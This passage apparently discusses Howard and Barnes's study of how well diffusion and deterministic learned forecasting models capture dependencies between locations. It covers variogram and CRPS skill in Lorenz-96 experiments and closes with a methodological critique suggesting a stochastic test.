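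To isolate the relationships between gauges, Howard and Barnes shuffled the samples separately at each gauge. The energy score hardly changed, but the variogram score changed a lot.

Howard and Barnes then looked for the cause in Lorenz-96, a chaotic toy model of the atmosphere with 40 variables arranged in a circle. The ratio of variogram skill to CRPS skill was 0.75 for a diffusion model, at most 0.58 for a deterministic network started from slightly different states, and 0.91 for the true equations with the same spread as the diffusion model. Training on the equivalent of up to 170 years of weather did not close the gap. They conclude that learned models have a structural weakness here that physical models don't.

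Howard and Barnes scored every forecast against a single outcome. Their Lorenz-96 network received the full, exact starting state, so the spread of its samples came from its own errors, as in Greenbury and colleagues' simulations. The sea-level forecasts involve real uncertainty, but only one future is observed for each. A version of Lorenz-96 with hidden variables or random perturbations, and a reference ensemble for each starting state, would test whether diffusion models also get the relationships wrong when the future is random.
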